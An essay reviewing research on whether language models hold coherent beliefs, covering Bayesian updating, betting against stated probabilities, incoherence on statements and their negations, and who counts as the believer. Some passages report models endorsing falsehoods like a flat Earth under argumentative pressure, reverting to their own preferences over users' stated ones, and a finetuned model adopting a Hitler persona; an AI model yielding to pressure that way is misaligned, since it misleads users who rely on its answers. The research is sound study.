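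Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, gave three tests to seven models, the strongest of which were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one test, a model saw some of a patient's measurements and gave a probability of diabetes, then saw the rest and gave a new probability. The researchers also asked how likely the new measurements were if the patient had diabetes (*a*) and if not (*b*). If *p* is the first probability, Bayes' rule says that the second should be

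*pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

With invented values of 0.4 for *p*, 0.6 for *a* and 0.2 for *b*, the calculated probability is about 0.67. The average squared gap between the models' second probability and the calculated one was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. These figures correspond to typical gaps of about 24 to 50 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis worse than the first, although it was based on more information.

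The models had to answer this test with a single character, so they could not reason in writing first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that written reasoning makes a great difference. They invented families of proteins and laboratory experiments, so that no model could know the answers in advance, and compared models' probabilities with the correct ones. Without written reasoning, all five models they tried soon went badly wrong. With it, the three models that could reason in writing came close to the exact answer on the simpler version of the task. A model that updates poorly may therefore have the ability to update well but no chance to use it.

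In another test, Pal and colleagues asked models for probabilities on 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then had them bet on the same questions against a market price. Each model bet on the side favoured by its stated probability at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. Yet each model mostly bet the same way whether it had to maximise its average winnings or follow a more cautious rule. Something fairly steady was guiding the bets, but it did not match the probabilities the models had stated.

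A changed belief could explain part of this, because the model saw the market's probability in the betting prompt and was told to form its own estimate. A forecaster who starts at 60 per cent and learns that the market says 45 might reasonably move to 50. She would then bet less, but still on yes. The market's probability alone gives her no reason to go below 45 and bet on no. Asking the model for its probability again straight after the bet would show whether its estimate had crossed the market's. If it had not, the model had failed to act on its belief.

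A model's preferences could also explain why its actions don't match its beliefs. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the ones a user specified. Risk aversion could explain why a model refuses a bet, but not why it bets on the wrong side. On tasks without a market price, Smolin and Wilder found that capable models' decisions matched their stated probabilities much more closely.

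In the third test, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether they defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to +1, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama averaged 0.04 when the researchers read its confidence from its next-token probabilities, and 0.59 when they estimated it from repeated answers. Some of Llama's apparent inconsistency therefore came from how they measured its confidence.

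### A statement and its negation

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested more directly whether models' answers follow the rules of probability. In each of 160 cases, exactly one of three labels was correct. For example, the labels might be that a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers asked separately whether each label was correct and whether it was not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. A model's probabilities of answering "yes" to the two questions in a pair should add up to 1.

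One study compared Jev, a model that answers set questions with a probability instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, a language model whose written reasoning was switched off. The study measured Qwen's probabilities in two ways.

| Source of the probability | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | Pairs with both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 6.7% |
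| Qwen, chance that its next token is "yes" rather than "no" | 0.293 | 66.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen, probability stated in words | 0.122 | 11.9% | 11.9% |

On the next-token measure, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. Its answers were no more consistent where it was confident, which suggests a general tendency to answer "no" rather than weak opinions about particular cases. Jev's violations were concentrated where it was uncertain, as one would expect from partial beliefs with some error in them. These violations were about five times as large as the variation between repeated answers, so chance does not explain them.

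### Do stronger models do better?

A test can't separate consistency from accuracy if every question has one right answer. A model that gets them all right will also be consistent, even if it looked up each answer separately. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* by writing multiple-choice questions on which every option was correct. One could, for example, ask a model for a day on which a museum is open, accept Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, and check whether the model keeps to its choice as the conversation goes on. Size alone did not make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics did. However, models with that training also made more logical errors.

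Results on other measures are more favourable. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put irrelevant sentences in front of questions, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. On one benchmark, high school statistics, newer models' answers tended to be more stable. Stable answers were also more likely to be right, but how much more likely depended on the subject. Given a right and a wrong answer picked at random, the right one would be more stable about 92 per cent of the time on arithmetic word problems, but only 60 per cent on the statistics questions.

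In Pal and colleagues' study, models that diagnosed diabetes more accurately also updated more consistently, but accuracy predicted much less well whether models would bet on their beliefs. The study tested only seven models, so these correlations are rough. Graham and colleagues dispute a separate finding that random variation accounts for a growing share of errors as models get larger. There is no single trend, because a model can get better at arithmetic with probabilities without getting better at acting on them.

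### Giving way under argument

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of facts that almost nobody doubts. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The false claims were that the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was faked, evolution is false, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and 2 + 2 = 5. Over 20 turns, the researchers appealed to friendship and trust, or argued that a model's convictions are only statistics from its training text, but offered no evidence for the claims.

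Every model gave way at some point, either by endorsing a false claim or by suspending judgement. Some newer models held out longer and resisted the appeals to friendship, but eventually yielded to sceptical arguments. The scoring was strict, since a model counted as giving way at a turn if it did so in any of five runs. A model that gives way one time in ten would count as giving way 41 per cent of the time.

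Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models did not treat these propositions as core beliefs, which are beliefs that much else depends on and that a person protects even when she can't answer an argument against them. They are right not to conclude that the models had no beliefs about these propositions, because people can also give up their beliefs too easily.

It is less clear that the models changed their minds. A student may admit in a philosophy seminar that she can't be sure the table exists, then put her coffee down on it. After accepting that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp. Sokol and colleagues compare this to the way a person's beliefs affect their other thoughts, but a model that was playing along would elaborate in the same way. Their prompts discouraged hypothetical agreement, and they excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they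 accept that a model could still pretend without saying so. A tester could check for this, as with the actor who plays a flat-earther, by asking the model in the same conversation to plan a flight from Australia to South America and seeing whether the route suits a round Earth.

### Are people any better?

People also break the rules of probability. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people judged a politically active woman called Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that earlier models broke the rules in systematic ways that resembled people's errors. Jessica (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, recounts an exchange in which someone objects to a speaker's use of the word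 "beliefs" for language models. The speaker replies that it isn't clear that people's beliefs are consistent either.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect consistency, since by that standard nobody has beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) also allows that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that do not form a valid set of probabilities. The comparison lowers the standard but doesn't show that a given model meets it. Showing that requires comparing the kinds of mistakes and how often they occur.

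According to support theory, a psychological account that Li and colleagues describe, people's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to about 1, but their probabilities for three or more alternatives judged separately usually add up to more than 1. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, which fits the human pattern. Qwen's next-token probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to only about 0.74, whereas people's add up to about 1. Jev's errors could therefore be excused as human-like more easily than Qwen's. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

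Sokol and colleagues did not try their script on people, so their study can't show that people would have held out longer. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that models simulating people changed their stance more often than the people did, though the people who changed moved further than the models. This result measures how well models imitate people, and a model might change its stance less often when it answers as itself.

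### When inconsistency is a fault

A novelist can write that a museum is closed on Mondays in one book and open on Mondays in the next without making a mistake. She would be making a mistake if she believed that a real museum was both open and closed on Mondays. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) attribute this difference to the standards that apply to belief and imagination. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, but imagining something false is not a defect.

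They distinguish irrational systems, which break norms of rationality that apply to them, from arational ones, such as toasters, to which no such norms apply. They argue that a model which has only learned to predict text is also arational. Its inner states work as they should if they help it predict that text, even if they misrepresent the world. Since the text contains contradictions, a model that reproduces them may be doing what it was trained to do.

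Further training can change this if developers reward truthful answers, because the model's inner states can then acquire the function of being true. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so they conflict with that function, and the model ought to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues extend the argument to degrees of belief. Suppose a model has a degree of belief of 0.6 that the museum is open on Monday and 0.6 that it is not. If a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not the museum is open. With 0.5 for each, they would add up to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. A model that aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to prefer the coherent pair, even if it doesn't know whether the museum is open.

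One proposed measure of a model's degree of belief is the probability that it assents to a question, divided by the probability that it either assents or dissents. If it says "yes" with probability 0.56, says "no" with probability 0.24 and otherwise evades the question, its degree of belief is 0.7. Li and colleagues' next-token measure is close to this definition, and it made Qwen look much less coherent than its own stated probabilities did. Either Qwen's degrees of belief are very incoherent or the definition also measures a habit of saying "no". The second seems more likely, since Qwen's answers were no more coherent where it was confident.

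The account has other difficulties. Raters reward answers they believe or like, which may not be true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that norms for updating beliefs on evidence do not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a model. On that view, the models that updated badly on diabetes were not irrational. This seems too lenient, because Hofweber and colleagues accept that people get evidence from what others tell them, and a prompt that reports a patient's blood test looks like the same kind of evidence.

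They also point out that a finetuned model has learned from contradictory text but has also been trained to be truthful. To separate these two influences, they propose training models on text whose coherence researchers control. Making each document consistent would not be enough. Suppose three authors each list museums A, B and C from oldest to newest, as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A. A model that learned the majority view on each pair would learn a circular ordering, even though each author's list is consistent. Betz and Richardson mention such voting paradoxes as a possible reason for inconsistency in models.

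The argument also limits what a sceptic can say. She can argue that a model's answers are too incoherent to express beliefs, and she can call the model defective, as one might call a calculator that gave two answers to the same sum. But if she calls the model irrational, she implies that it has beliefs, or something very like them, that ought to fit together.

### Who holds the belief?

Before concluding that a model is inconsistent, a tester has to decide whether the same believer gave the conflicting answers, because two people can disagree without either contradicting themselves. Goldstein and Lederman's formula specifies when "a system" has a belief, but not whether the system is the trained network, a single conversation or a character that the network plays. David Chalmers named *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* after this question.

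Suppose one user pastes in a new notice that the museum is closed on Mondays, and another pastes in an old leaflet listing it as open every day. The model advises the first to avoid Monday and the second to come on Monday. If the network is the believer, it has contradictory beliefs. If each conversation is a believer, the two disagree, and each has responded sensibly to its evidence. A third user might ask for a dialogue between a careful guide and a caretaker who gets the days wrong. If characters are believers, that one conversation contains two.

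Filbry and colleagues provide some evidence on whether to attribute beliefs to the network or to a single conversation. They asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film's score reaching one threshold and reaching a higher one, and looked for sets of bets that would guarantee the model a loss. For example, someone who pays 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if an event happens and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't spends 1.10 and gets back 1. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, they found such bets in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they asked the questions together, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 cases for Gemma 4 31B.

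Inconsistent answers across conversations suggest that the network has no lasting representation that all its conversations share, at least for forecasts like these. If so, a single conversation is a better candidate for the believer than the network is. But answers within a conversation may be consistent only because the model can see its earlier answers and match them. To rule this out, a tester would have to ask, in the same conversation, about consequences that can't be derived from the earlier answers by simple arithmetic.

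Even within a single conversation, a model may lack a belief it seems to have. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a guessing game in which a model must secretly choose something and answer questions about it. The choice doesn't appear in the text, so the model's answers could all fit a hedgehog even if it never chose one. A tester could stop the game after ten questions and ask for the animal many times, restarting from that same point each time. If the model sometimes names a hedgehog and sometimes a mole, it probably hadn't chosen either.

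Characters need a similar check. Other researchers had finetuned a model on harmless-looking details from Hitler's biography and reported that it adopted his persona. When Graham and colleagues tested this model, it often answered "Who are you?" as Hitler. But it was just as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?". A character who believed he was Hitler would not usually think the user was Hitler too. The finetuning seems to have made the model bring up Hitler in general, and there is little reason to treat the character as a separate believer.

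Treating conversations as separate believers is justified only if it helps explain their answers, and the same is true of positing a separate fragment for each failed item. If two conversations begin with different leaflets, the leaflets explain why the answers differ and predict how the model will answer questions about taxis and school classes in each conversation. Calling the conversations two believers explains nothing if they began with the same words and ended with opposite answers. If the model gives the same answer in most fresh conversations, the network is a good candidate for the believer, and the occasional opposite answer is a lapse. If the answers vary and nothing in the prompts explains why, the network has no settled belief about the closing day, though one may still form within a particular conversation.
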